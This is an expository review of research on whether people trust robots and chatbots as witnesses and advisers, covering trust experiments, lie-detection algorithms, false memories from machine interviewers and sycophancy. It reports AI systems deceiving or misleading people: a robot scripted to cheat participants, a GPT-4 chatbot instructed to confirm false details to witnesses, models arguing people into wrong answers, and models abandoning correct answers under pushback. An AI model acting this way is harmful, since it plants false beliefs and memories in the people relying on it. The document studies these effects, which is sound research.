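A Virginia Tech thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), argues that new terms such as AI-testimony do little to help people decide which systems to rely on. It proposes that philosophers model AI systems as human testifiers without claiming that they are testifiers. The proposal is based on Mary Hesse's account of analogy in science. Physicists, for example, model gas molecules as billiard balls. Molecules move and collide as the balls do, but they have no colour, and physicists must investigate whether other properties carry over.

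Comparing machines with human witnesses is useful for judging corroboration. Two human witnesses who agree are more convincing if they haven't conferred. The analogy suggests that when two chatbots agree, we should ask what they have in common. Ten copies of one model that all say the museum is closed may be repeating one mistake, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than that of ten independent witnesses. But the analogy can also mislead, as when Baley interpreted a robot's hesitation as he might have interpreted a guilty man's. We can answer the questions it suggests about machines only by testing machines.

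### What ordinary people think

Wheeler brought public opinion into this debate. His earlier chapter, *Giving Robots a Voice* (2017), suggests that if courts go by ordinary people's intuitions about who has intentions, the case for admitting robots as witnesses is strong.

Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, tested some of these intuitions. He recruited 399 people in the United States through an online work platform and analysed 333 responses, excluding people who failed a check, answered too fast or were not native speakers of English. Each person read one version of a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist. A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and does not want to be disturbed, so he says that she is not in the hotel. Depending on the version, Ken was an experienced employee or an advanced robot, and the manager was either in her office or had just gone out,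 which made his statement true by accident.

| | Human Ken lied | Robot Ken lied |
|---|---|---|
| Statement false | 92% | 92% |
| Statement true by accident | 75% | 64% |

The gap in the second row was not statistically significant, but with only 143 people in those two groups, the result is compatible with no difference or with one of about 25 percentage points. In every version, roughly three-quarters or more of the participants said that Ken intended to deceive the guest. When the statement was accidentally true, they said this significantly more often of the human than of the robot. Participants also rated how much blame Ken deserved on a scale from 1 to 7, and Kneer found no significant difference between the human and the robot.

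The story tells participants that the robot can make its own decisions and "thinks" the manager is in her office, so they judged whether a robot with thoughts can lie, not whether any real robot has thoughts. They also read about only one small lie, which did them no harm.

In an earlier experiment, by contrast, a robot cheated people out of money. For *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had 40 undergraduates each spend 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot. Ackerman describes the set-up in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*. An operator secretly controlled Robovie, which made scripted small talk and then refereed a game. Students could win $20 by finding at least seven items in two minutes. The researchers made the game easy enough for everyone to win, but Robovie always counted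 only five. It told students who objected, "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that."

Most of the students argued with Robovie, and some accused it of lying or cheating, one of the researchers told Live Science in *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm*. In interviews afterwards, 65 per cent held Robovie at least partly accountable. On the whole, they held it less accountable than they would a person and more accountable than a vending machine. Half thought it was conscious, but only about 30 per cent thought it had emotions.

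With 40 students, the true share of people who would call the robot accountable could be anywhere from about 50 to 80 per cent. Robovie had also told the students "I am responsible", according to Time, and the researchers' own *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) labels this stage "Claiming Responsibility; Asserting Authority". Students who called the robot accountable were therefore partly agreeing with it. They had also played the game themselves, so they had good reason to think the robot's count was wrong. The experiment therefore measured how people treat a machine they think is wrong, not how readily they believe one.

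Neither study shows that robots can testify. People may say that a robot lied because they think it has a mind, or because "lied" is the most convenient word for what it did. The results do count against the claim that people blame only the programmer. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, worry that people who blame a machine may excuse its owners and designers. But in a study reported in Brewer Gillham (2024), *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, people judged three deceptive robots and usually blamed developers or other third parties for the deceptions they found unacceptable. Kneer's participants could not blame third parties, because his only question about blame was how much Ken deserved.

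## Whom do people believe when a person and a machine disagree?

The students who argued with Robovie had played the game themselves, so they could tell its count was wrong. Someone who hears a person and a machine give different answers often can't check them and must decide which to believe. Psychologists have studied this choice most directly in young children, who rely on other people to tell them what things are called.

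### Children with two informants

*Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the standard method. A child first watches two informants name familiar objects. One gets every name right, and the other gets every name wrong, perhaps calling a ball a shoe. The informants then give conflicting names for an object the child has never seen, and the experimenter asks the child what it is called. Because the child doesn't already know the name, the answer shows which informant the child believes. Children aged four and over usually side with the one who was right before. This is an example of selective trust, which means believing one informant over another because of its record or its kind.

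Researchers pair a robot informant with a human one and vary which has the better record of accuracy. If the robot were always the accurate one, they couldn't tell whether a child who chose it was following its record or just liked robots.

Four studies have used versions of this method. Li and Yow tested children in Singapore (*Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, 2024). Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed children videos online (*When is it right for a robot to be wrong?*, 2024). Geng, Zeng and Huang added voice assistants (*Living in a digital ecology*, 2025). Mao tested Chinese children on four subjects for a master's thesis at Oxford (*How do children trust STEM And Non-STEM information from robots?*, 2025).

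| Study | Children | What each child saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Yow | 120, aged 3 to 5 | One informant, a robot or a person | Equal trust after right answers. After wrong ones, younger children trusted the person more and older children treated both alike |
| Geng and colleagues | 180, average age 4 | One informant, a voice assistant, robot or person | Machines lost trust after wrong answers, but people did not |
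| Stower and colleagues | 111, aged 3 to 6 | A robot and a person | Children preferred the accurate one, or the robot if both were accurate |
| Mao | 107, average age 5½ | A robot and a person who disagreed | Children generally preferred the accurate one, whichever it was |

All four studies found that children consider a machine's past accuracy. The studies differ on whether children forgive a person's mistakes, and age probably explains much of the difference. The younger children in the Singapore study and the children in Geng's study were the ones who kept trusting an inaccurate person. The children in Geng's study had just turned four on average, and those in Mao's were about a year and a half older. The Singapore study is the best evidence for an effect of age because it compared younger and older children on the same task.

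Study design also matters, because a child who accepts the only name offered, even from a person who has been wrong, hasn't chosen that person over a machine. When Stower and Mao had children choose between an inaccurate person and an accurate robot, the children generally preferred the robot.

Study design may also explain why the children Stower tested preferred a robot to an equally accurate person, while those in Singapore trusted the two equally. If children accept nearly everything an accurate informant tells them, a robot and a person tested separately will both score near the maximum, hiding any preference. When the two contradict each other, even a slight liking for robots can determine which one children believe. That liking may not last, since PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* cautions that the novelty of robots could have influenced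 the children.

Children in Stower's study were also more likely to think an inaccurate person had made mistakes on purpose than to think an inaccurate robot had. This might help explain why younger children forgive people, because someone who calls a ball a shoe on purpose may be joking and still know the right word.

The subject of the question also matters. In Mao's study, the informants' past accuracy influenced children most clearly when the task was naming objects. On questions about physical science, children tended to direct their questions to the robot, even when it had been inaccurate, but then accepted the person's answer. A study that measured only whom they asked would have reached the opposite conclusion from one that measured only whose answer they accepted.

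### Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion

Research on adults has mostly concerned advice, and its two best-known findings have opposite names. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported one of them, **algorithm aversion**, in 2015. Participants could earn a bonus for accurate forecasts of, for example, how well business students would do. They chose whether the bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had first seen the model's forecasts and how they turned out were less likely than the others to choose the model, even when they had seen it do better than the person. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes people as "less forgiving" of a machine's errors than of a human's.

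Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported **algorithm appreciation** in 2019. They asked people to estimate something, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then showed them advice and let them revise the estimate. The advice was the same, but some participants believed it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Those who believed it came from an algorithm moved their estimates further towards it.

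The usual measure in such experiments is the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves towards the advice as a fraction of the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If you guess 70 kilograms, hear 80 and settle on 74, you have given the advice a weight of 0.4.

The two findings are compatible because Logg's participants took advice from an algorithm they had not seen fail, while Dietvorst's had watched the model make mistakes. The literature looks more contradictory than it is, partly because many researchers now use "aversion" for any preference for humans over machines.

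Two large meta-analyses have examined which preference is more common. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 442 results from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People favoured AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment (d = 0.27). Otherwise they favoured humans (d = −0.50). Here d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of the AI would be higher than a random rating of the human about 58 per cent of the time when d is 0.27, and lower about 64 per cent of the time when d is −0.50.

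*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which covers two decades of experiments on consumers, found a small average aversion (d = −0.21) that had nearly vanished in the most recent years. The two reviews disagree about robots. The first found more appreciation for robots than for disembodied algorithms, while the second found that robots got the worst reception. Neither review can isolate the effect of having a body, because the studies they compared differed in many other ways. For example, a robot that drives a car and a program that sorts invoices also do different tasks.

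### Identical answers from a person, a robot and a computer

*Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti, 2021) describes an Italian experiment in which 75 people judged the distance between two dots that flashed on a screen. They then saw a partner's estimate and could choose a final answer anywhere between that estimate and their own. A third of them believed the partner was another participant, a third a computer, and a third iCub, a humanoid robot. The same algorithm produced the estimates in all three groups, so only the partner's apparent identity differed. Participants never learned the true distances, so they could not check anyone's accuracy.

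The average weight of advice was 0.35 for the robot, 0.26 for the computer and 0.23 for the person. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed over the 66 rounds, which is consistent with people starting with a high opinion of robots and gradually adjusting it. When the partner's estimate in the first round was far from their own, people in the robot group went on to rely heavily on the robot, while those in the other groups relied less on their partners.

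However, the groups differed in more than the label. The robot group had met iCub beforehand. The robot had looked at them, greeted them and leaned towards a tablet as if ready to play, whereas the other groups met nobody. The researchers also combined data from separate studies. The extra trust in the robot may have come from the meeting or from other differences between the groups.

All three groups gave their partner too little weight. Participants' errors averaged about 20 per cent of the true distance and the partner's about 10 per cent, yet people rated themselves slightly more accurate than their partner. If both sets of errors are unbiased and independent, the best weight for each estimate is proportional to one over its squared error. The partner should therefore get four times the participant's weight, or 0.8 of the total. The table shows the approximate final error at different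 weights.

| Weight given to the partner | Typical final error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the partner) | 20% |
| 0.23 (person) | 16% |
| 0.26 (computer) | 15% |
| 0.35 (robot) | 13% |
| 0.8 (best) | 9% |

The people who favoured the robot therefore came closest to using their partner well, but only because the partner happened to be good. If the partner had been much worse than they were, the same favouritism would have made them less accurate.

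### Advice from language models

Language models can argue for their answers, unlike the algorithms in the early experiments. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about physics, logic and probability, then discussed five of the questions by text with an "advisor", which was either the language model GPT-5 or another participant. The researchers assigned the answer each advisor had to argue for, which was sometimes wrong, and participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

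People ended up agreeing with the model 83 per cent of the time and with the human advisor 65 per cent of the time. When an advisor disagreed with them in the first conversation, before it had any track record, they ended up agreeing with the model 83 per cent of the time and with the human 50 per cent of the time.

The researchers did not tell participants whether their advisor was a person or a model, but 94 per cent of those who talked to the model guessed correctly. So the gap could come from what people think of AI or from what the model wrote. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisors'. The human advisors were ordinary participants with no special knowledge of the questions, so the result does not show that people would believe a model over an expert.

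Other studies suggest that the content of advice matters more than its label. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which people received the same advice labelled as coming from a human or an AI, and finds that they changed their beliefs similarly under either label. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports that the weight of advice was 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert.

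Jones's human advisors were much less persuasive when they argued for a falsehood, which was useful to their listeners. In the last conversation, where the advisor always disagreed, they persuaded people 65 per cent of the time when arguing for the truth and 33 per cent when arguing for a falsehood. The model persuaded them 78 and 63 per cent of the time, respectively. The likelihood ratio was about 2 for the human advisors and 1.2 for the model, so finding the model convincing was poor evidence that it was right. The experiment was too small to establish that the two ratios differ.

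### When a machine says that a person is lying

In most of these adult experiments, the machine contradicts the participant's own opinion, but a lie detector contradicts someone else's statement. When it labels the statement a lie, whoever is judging has to decide whether to believe the person or the machine.

In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), people each wrote one true and one false description of their weekend plans. The researchers trained a program on these texts, and it classified 67 per cent of them correctly. Another 2,040 people then judged one statement each, knowing that half of the statements were lies. They earned 50 pence for a correct judgement, and a writer they accused of lying could lose a bonus.

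Without the program, judges accused only 19 per cent of authors of lying, which fits truth-default, the tendency to assume that others are honest. They were right 46 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing. When the researchers gave every judge in a group the program's verdict, accusations rose to 30 per cent. These judges accepted 87 per cent of "true" verdicts but only 40 per cent of "lie" verdicts.

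The program's error rates partly justify this. Half the statements were lies, and the program flagged 81 per cent of the lies but also 47 per cent of the true statements. As a result, 63 per cent of its "lie" verdicts and 73 per cent of its "true" verdicts were correct. Judges who cared only about their own 50 pence should still have followed both kinds of verdict. But the judges did not know these rates, and some may have wanted to be more than 63 per cent sure before costing a stranger money.

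Another group could buy the verdict for 5 pence, and 31 per cent did. The buyers followed 85 per cent of the "lie" verdicts. They do not seem to have been already more inclined to accuse people. In a fourth group, judges who asked for a verdict but did not get one made accusations 28 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those who did not ask. The difference was not statistically significant.

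Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that people who would not have asked for a verdict ignore one that they get anyway. Their figures fit this explanation. If 31 per cent of the judges who got a verdict unasked had behaved like those who bought one, and the other 69 per cent had accused one author in five whatever the verdict, judges would have made accusations after 40 per cent of "lie" verdicts and 15 per cent of "true" ones. The actual figures were 40 and 13 per cent. Other explanations are still possible, such as that paying for a verdict makes people more committed to it.

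Nils Köbis, who worked on the study, says in Neuroscience News' *AI Increases Lie Accusations, Changing How We Trust and Detect Deception* that AI could become "an excuse for people to conveniently hide behind". The study's data give this idea little support. Judges were more likely to ask for the program's verdict if they thought it was a better judge than they were, but not if they expected to feel guilty about a false accusation.

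Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, seem to have found the reverse, that people resist a machine's accusations. They showed 373 people statements about experiences such as operations and car accidents, each with a verdict from a fictitious AI on a scale from −50 (certain lie) to 50 (certain truth). Participants marked their own judgement on the same scale. The researchers told half the participants that the AI was 89 per cent accurate, and the other half that it was 54 per cent accurate.

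Participants' judgements were on average 19 points closer to "truth" than the AI's verdict when it called a statement a lie, and 5 points closer to "lie" when it called a statement true. The more confident the AI was, the further their judgements were from its verdict.

The effect of confidence is partly arithmetic. The participants' marker started at zero, so someone who always moves it half as far as the AI's will end up 5 points from a verdict of 10 and 20 points from a verdict of 40, while giving the AI the same weight each time. Truth-default can explain why people held back more from accusations, which the arithmetic cannot. If people lean towards believing the statements they read, they will end up further from "lie" verdicts than from "true" ones, even if they don't especially distrust machines that accuse.

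Participants did lose accuracy, though. Loconte and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher for truthfulness than a randomly chosen lie. With the better AI, this was 0.90 for the AI alone and 0.76 for the participants using it. Halving every score would not have lowered accuracy, because the statements would have stayed in the same order, so participants must have overruled the AI on particular statements and often been wrong.

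Disregarding its confidence was no mistake, because the researchers had assigned the confidence levels at random, so a verdict given with high confidence was no more likely to be correct than one given with low confidence. Confidence does not always put people off. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people found an AI more useful when it expressed high confidence, and low confidence led them to reject even accurate suggestions.

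The two lie-detector studies can both be right because they use different baselines. Von Schenk and colleagues compare judges who have a machine with judges who don't, and find that those with the machine make more accusations. Loconte and colleagues compare people with the machine, and find that people make fewer accusations than it does. Von Schenk's figures show both effects. Judges accused 19 per cent of authors without the program and 30 per cent with it, while the program labelled 64 per cent of the statements lies. The program therefore moved the judges' accusation rate about a quarter of the way towards its own, which is similar to the weight the Italian participants gave to a computer's estimate.

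### Preferring a source and using it well

A study of charitable giving suggests that people can prefer a source without acting on its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and others received no advice. The researchers truthfully told those who had a discussion whether they were talking to ChatGPT or a person. Participants rated the chatbot much more trustworthy than the human adviser (d = 0.92). But the average pledge was £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences were not statistically significant.

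This evidence that trust has no effect on behaviour is weaker than it looks. When advisors suggested an amount, the chatbot's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human advisors' £35.90, so people who followed the chatbot would have given almost the same as people who followed a human. To test whether trust changes behaviour, the experiment needed advisors who made different recommendations.

People can also follow a source they say they dislike. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which teachers were more likely to let an unfairly low grade stand if they believed it came from an AI rather than a human.

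Neither ratings nor obedience shows whether people use a source correctly. Suppose two people each disagree with a chatbot on ten questions. The chatbot is right on five, and they are right on the other five. Both switch to the chatbot's answer five times, so they appear to rely on it equally. But if one switches only when the chatbot is right and the other only when it is wrong, the first gets all ten answers correct and the second gets none. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) therefore measures how often people keep a correct answer when an AI contradicts it, as well as how often they switch.

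People in the other experiments by Jones and colleagues did badly on this measure. In one, the advisor was an earlier language model, which argued against an answer that the participant had got right and felt about 95 per cent sure of. Among participants who had seen the correct answers to earlier questions, 67 per cent gave up their own correct answer if the advisor had been right four times in a row, compared with 21 per cent if it had been wrong four times. Among those who never saw the correct answers, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

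A good record therefore made people easier to mislead. An advisor that has been right four times out of four usually deserves more trust, but the experimenters had arranged for this one to be wrong the fifth time.

The result without feedback is more worrying, because people often ask chatbots about things they cannot check. In another of the experiments, participants never learned the right answers, and the last conversation was about a question they were unsure of. The model persuaded 90 per cent of them if it had argued for the right answer in all four earlier conversations, and 89 per cent if it had argued for the wrong one every time. Those it had misled rated it as wrong more often than the others did, but they still followed its advice.

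## Can a machine's account change what a human witness remembers?

Most people who followed a chatbot's wrong answers in those experiments did not know the right ones. A witness to a robbery saw it happen, so they might be harder for a machine to mislead. Psychologists have tested this with a method they first developed to study human interviewers.

### The misinformation effect

In 1974 the American psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. As Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025) recount in *The history of an idea*, people gave higher speeds when asked about cars that "smashed into" each other than about cars that "hit" each other. A week later, those who had heard "smashed" were also more likely to say they had seen broken glass, although there was none.

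Hundreds of later experiments have followed the same three stages. Participants see an event, such as a staged theft, then receive an account of it, and finally take a memory test. The account contains false details for one group, the misled group, but not for the control group. The **misinformation effect** is how much worse the misled group does on the test than the control group, for example by reporting more of the false details. Researchers need the control group because people misremember some things even without being misled.

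Because the test covers only the event, it measures how much people took from an account without requiring them to say whether they trusted its source. This is useful because people's stated trust in a machine often doesn't match what they do with its answers.

However, some participants may repeat a false detail only because they think the researchers want that answer, so the effect does not measure belief alone. In *The misinformation effect* (2026), Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues tested this by showing people a car accident made in the video game Grand Theft Auto, followed by statements from supposed fellow witnesses, some of which gave the wrong traffic sign. When participants had to bet points on their answers, which rewarded them for reporting what they remembered, the effect was smaller but did not disappear.

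People also forget where they learned something. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) found that people were poor at recalling whether an AI or a human had written what they read. A witness could therefore repeat a machine's false detail as their own memory, even if they would have rejected it had they remembered its source.

### Robot interviewers

The best-known experiment with a robot found no misinformation effect from the robot. In *Eyewitnesses Are Misled by Human but Not Robot Interviewers* (2013), Bethel, Eakin and colleagues showed 101 people a slideshow of a man who pretends to fix a chair and steals money and a calculator from a drawer (Mississippi State University, *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track*, 2013). Either a person or NAO, a small humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator, then interviewed each participant. In half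 the interviews, the interviewer mentioned objects that had not been in the slides.

Recall was 40 per cent less accurate than in the control group when a person asked the misleading questions, but hardly less accurate when the robot asked them. The scripts were identical, and Cindy Bethel, who led the study, says her team told the human interviewers to be "as robotic as possible".

The human interviewers had a large effect (d = 0.83, in standard deviations), and the test statistic for the robot implies a d of about 0.1. But each of the four groups had only about 24 people, so the robot's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. The published abstract reports separate tests of the human and robot effects but no test of the difference between them. A rough calculation from its figures suggests that if robots and people were equally misleading, a gap this large would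 still occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

A later experiment by Bethel's group had a similar result. Children watched a slideshow of a crime and then talked to a human or robot interviewer who slipped in false information. Mother Jones' *Kids Are Especially Tough to Interview About Abuse. Are Robots the Solution?* (2020) reports that the robot misled them less than the human did.

Buchanan (2017), in *Reducing social demands in child eyewitness memory using robot interviewers*, compared how human and robot interviewers behaved when questioning children. Both were supposed to follow a protocol designed to get accurate accounts. But the human asked more questions, gave more affirmation and nonverbal encouragement, and broke the protocol by bringing in prior knowledge. The children's memories may therefore have suffered because of what the human did, and a robot that did the same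 might have misled them as much.

### Robots as fellow witnesses

Other researchers have had a robot supply false information as a partner or witness, rather than as a questioner. Huang, Cheng and Rajaram (2023), in *Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans*, used a procedure in which a partner's mistakes can spread to the participant. The partner does not have to be in the room. Carnero-Sierra and Menor (2021), in *Aging Does Not Enhance Social Contagion Effect*, produced false memories with written cards that supposedly showed another participant's answers.

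In two experiments with 120 people in total, a social robot occasionally gave participants wrong information before they took a word recognition test. Participants falsely remembered 77 per cent of the words it had wrongly supplied, and the researchers concluded that the robot's influence was as strong as a human's.

The 77 per cent probably includes some mistakes people would have made anyway. In *How social interactions affect emotional memory accuracy*, a similar experiment with a human partner, participants falsely recognized 56 per cent of the items the partner had supplied, but a control group that hadn't heard those items from anyone still falsely recognized 32 per cent of them.

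Huang's team also had the robot warn participants that it was unsure. A single warning did not help. Frequent warnings about particular words made people more cautious overall, but did not stop those words from becoming false memories. Warnings have worked better in much of the research on human sources. Loftus and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which warnings cut the misinformation effect by nearly half, even though they came only after the misinformation, but the results varied widely between studies.

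*Do not fear your robot overlords*, a thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, tested whether a robot's appearance affects how much its statement misleads people. Participants watched a video of a crime and then read a misleading witness statement that a robot had supposedly prepared. The robot looked human, mechanical or somewhere in between, and the in-between look can make people uneasy. Its appearance made no difference, even when the researchers drew participants' attention to how much they trusted the robot. But participants only read the robot's words, and a robot's appearance may matter more when it is in the room.

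### Chatbots as interviewers

Unlike Bethel's scripted robot, language models can respond to each answer. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. A quarter of them answered no questions before the memory test. The others answered 25 questions, five of them misleading, on a written form, from a chatbot with a fixed script, or from a chatbot that used the language model GPT-4 to comment on their answers. One misleading question was about a camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

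| Questioning before the memory test | False details accepted the same day | False details accepted a week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 20% |
| Written form | 22% | 29% |
| Scripted chatbot | 27% | 28% |
| Language model | 36% | 37% |

The researchers emphasize that false memories in the language model group lasted. But the gap between that group and the people who had answered no questions shrank from 26 percentage points to 16, because the second group made more mistakes after a week. The first memory test may have contributed to those added mistakes, because it also asked about false details such as a robber's tattoo.

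The scripted chatbot did not mislead participants significantly more than the form did, so there is little sign that people are especially suggestible when a machine asks the questions. The language model also gave feedback. It was instructed to call an answer "in line with the evidence" if the answer was correct or accepted one of the five false details, and "not in line with the evidence" if it contradicted the facts. But when one participant rightly doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have", and the participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

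Chan and colleagues attribute part of the effect to sycophancy, but this chatbot had been told to confirm false details, and in the tattoo exchange it contradicted the witness. The experiment shows that someone who wants to distort testimony can use a language model to do it, but not how often an ordinary chatbot would do this or whether a human giving the same feedback would do less damage. Loftus, who worked on the study, told The Atlantic in *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them."

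Some of the same researchers then compared conversation with reading in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025). After reading an article, 180 people read a summary of it, discussed it with a chatbot, or did neither. Some of the summaries and chatbots mixed in false points. The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the misleading summary produced only slightly more false memories than the honest versions, a difference that could be due to chance.

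Conversation may be more persuasive than text, or the chatbot may have repeated its false points more often, which is known to strengthen the misinformation effect. The experiment had 36 people in each group and no human partner for comparison, so it cannot separate these explanations.

A chatbot that asks neutral questions can help a witness remember. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (2025), Dando and Adam had 90 adults watch an event. Ten minutes later, a third gave a brief account to a chatbot, a third to a person, and a third gave none. In a full interview a week later, the chatbot group recalled an average of 57 correct details, compared with 52 for those who spoke to a person and 38 for those who gave no account. The chatbot group did not make significantly more errors.

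### Distrusting the source is little protection

People can notice that something is wrong with a source and still absorb what it tells them. In three studies reported in *Social perceptions of misinformation sources and memory* (Shao, 2026), participants read a story, answered an interviewer's questions about it and rated the interviewer's competence, sociability and morality. They gave lower ratings to interviewers whose questions contained outright falsehoods, but these ratings were unrelated to how accurately they remembered the story.

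The chatbot experiments fit this pattern. In the robbery study, how trustworthy participants found the AI did not predict how many false memories they formed. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, which had 1,223 participants, a misleading article influenced people's reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a human or an AI. Teaching people to be wary of AI lowered their general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the article's influence.

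The source does sometimes matter. *News as a form of post-event information* (2026) found that people accepted more misinformation from ABC News than from the less credible Daily Mail when they answered specific questions about a crime. Those participants probably already had firm opinions of both outlets. Someone who has known a robot or an interviewer for ten minutes has much less to go on, so their rating may reflect an opinion too weak to affect what they remember.

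### Why Bethel's robot did not mislead people

Chance could explain much of the conflict. In the robbery study, a plain written form produced an effect of about d = 0.64, and an effect of that size for the robot is consistent with Bethel's data. An experiment with 24 people per group would miss such an effect about four times in ten. The result with children makes chance a less convincing explanation, although it came from the same group of researchers.

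In a 2013 press article republished by Mississippi State University, Bilge Mutlu, a specialist in human–computer interaction, suggested another explanation: people have no good mental model of robots and so do not pick up behavioural cues from them. But all of Bethel's participants had already played a trivia game with NAO, and the robot in Huang's experiments did mislead people. In the robbery study, people with less experience of chatbots formed more false memories, which also runs contrary to Mutlu's explanation, while people with less experience of AI in general formed fewer. Both results are hard to interpret because the two kinds of experience usually go together.

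The robot's role might matter more. A fellow witness claims to know what happened, whereas an interviewer who was not there has less obvious authority. *Misinformation modality and its effects on memory* (Stoll, 2021) found that people accepted less misinformation in a direct interview than from a written narrative. Witnesses may also assume that a human interviewer has read the case file and that a robot is only reading out questions. The police chatbot overcame this disadvantage by mentioning its "records". However, the written form misled people without any such authority.

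Feedback explains more of the evidence. Human interviewers nod and encourage even when they try not to, whereas Bethel's robot followed a fixed script. GPT-4 also misled people more than a scripted chatbot that asked the same questions. Fluent speech may contribute, but no experiment has varied it separately from feedback. Feedback cannot explain why people believed a robot's written statement, so a machine that presents itself as a witness can probably influence people without it.

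An experiment to decide between these explanations would need a person and a robot to give the same false details, each acting as an interviewer in some sessions and a fellow witness in others. In each role, both would keep to a script in half the sessions and confirm participants' answers, in identical words, in the other half. Participants would bet on their answers and rate the source only after the memory test.

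The experiment would have to be large. Suppose misleading information has an effect size of 0.8 when it comes from a person and half that when it comes from a robot. The experiment would need four groups, with participants either misled or not misled by either a person or a robot. Detecting the difference four times out of five would take about 200 people per group, or 800 in total, to test a single role and style of questioning. Researchers could use fewer people by misleading each participant about only some details and using the rest for comparison.

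If the robot misled people less than the human did in every version, the cause would be something about robots themselves, and the researchers could then test whether spending a few hours with the robot removed the difference. If it misled them less only as an interviewer, the role would be the better explanation. If the difference appeared with scripted questions but disappeared when both interviewers gave the same feedback, that would suggest feedback was the cause. And if there was no difference even with scripted interviewers, the version closest to the 2013 experiment, the original result was probably chance.

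## How does questioning a machine differ from questioning a person?

Someone who doubts a person's answer can watch the person's manner, ask again, suggest an answer, challenge the one they got, threaten a penalty, or question another witness separately. People can try the same things on a chatbot, but the results mean something different.

### Watching demeanour

Demeanour is fairly weak evidence of lying, even in people. *Can a Robot Catch You Lying?* (Gonzalez-Billandon, Aroyo and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that police officers and other experienced professionals correctly tell lies from truths about 65 per cent of the time. If they are equally good at recognizing both, their judgement that someone is lying has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 (0.65 ÷ 0.35). In the paper's experiment, 26 people watched films of two robberies and answered questions about them, truthfully for one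 film and falsely for the other. They took longer to answer when they lied, and their pupils were wider. A program trained on such signs correctly classified 69 per cent of answers from people it had not been trained on.

The signs probably appear because inventing a story takes effort. A chatbot has no pupils, and its delays are a poor guide, so a questioner must rely mostly on its wording, which can mislead. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged the answers of OLMo-2 7B, a small open model. The model opened 80 per cent of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only 20 per cent of its correct answers. In a transcript from Huang and Zhang's *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a user disagrees with a correct calculation by Claude Haiku 4.5. The model writes that it will recalculate, but shows no working and gives a new, wrong result.

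### Repeating the question

People who are asked a question twice usually remember their first answer. They may repeat it to seem consistent, or change it because they think being asked again suggests it was wrong. Something similar happens with a chatbot, because it normally receives the earlier conversation, including its first answer, with each new message.

Huang and Zhang measured the effect of that previous answer by asking language models to judge moral dilemmas. They picked dilemmas on which a model's verdict varied, put its less common verdict into the conversation, and asked again. On average, the models switched about half as often as they would have if answering afresh. Asking twice in one conversation therefore understates how much a model's answers vary, and starting a new conversation each time gives a better estimate.

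Even then, one trial is not enough. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, point out that a model that gives way to a challenge 20 per cent of the time would appear never to give way in a test that records only its most likely reply. They therefore collected 20 replies to each question.

Repeating a question can reveal that a model is unsure, but it doesn't necessarily lead to a better answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that asking again did not correct models' wrong answers.

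### Asking leading questions

A leading question can change what a human witness remembers, as it did for the people who heard that the cars had "smashed". A leading question usually stays in a language model's context only until the conversation ends, but until then its wording can have a large effect on the model's answers.

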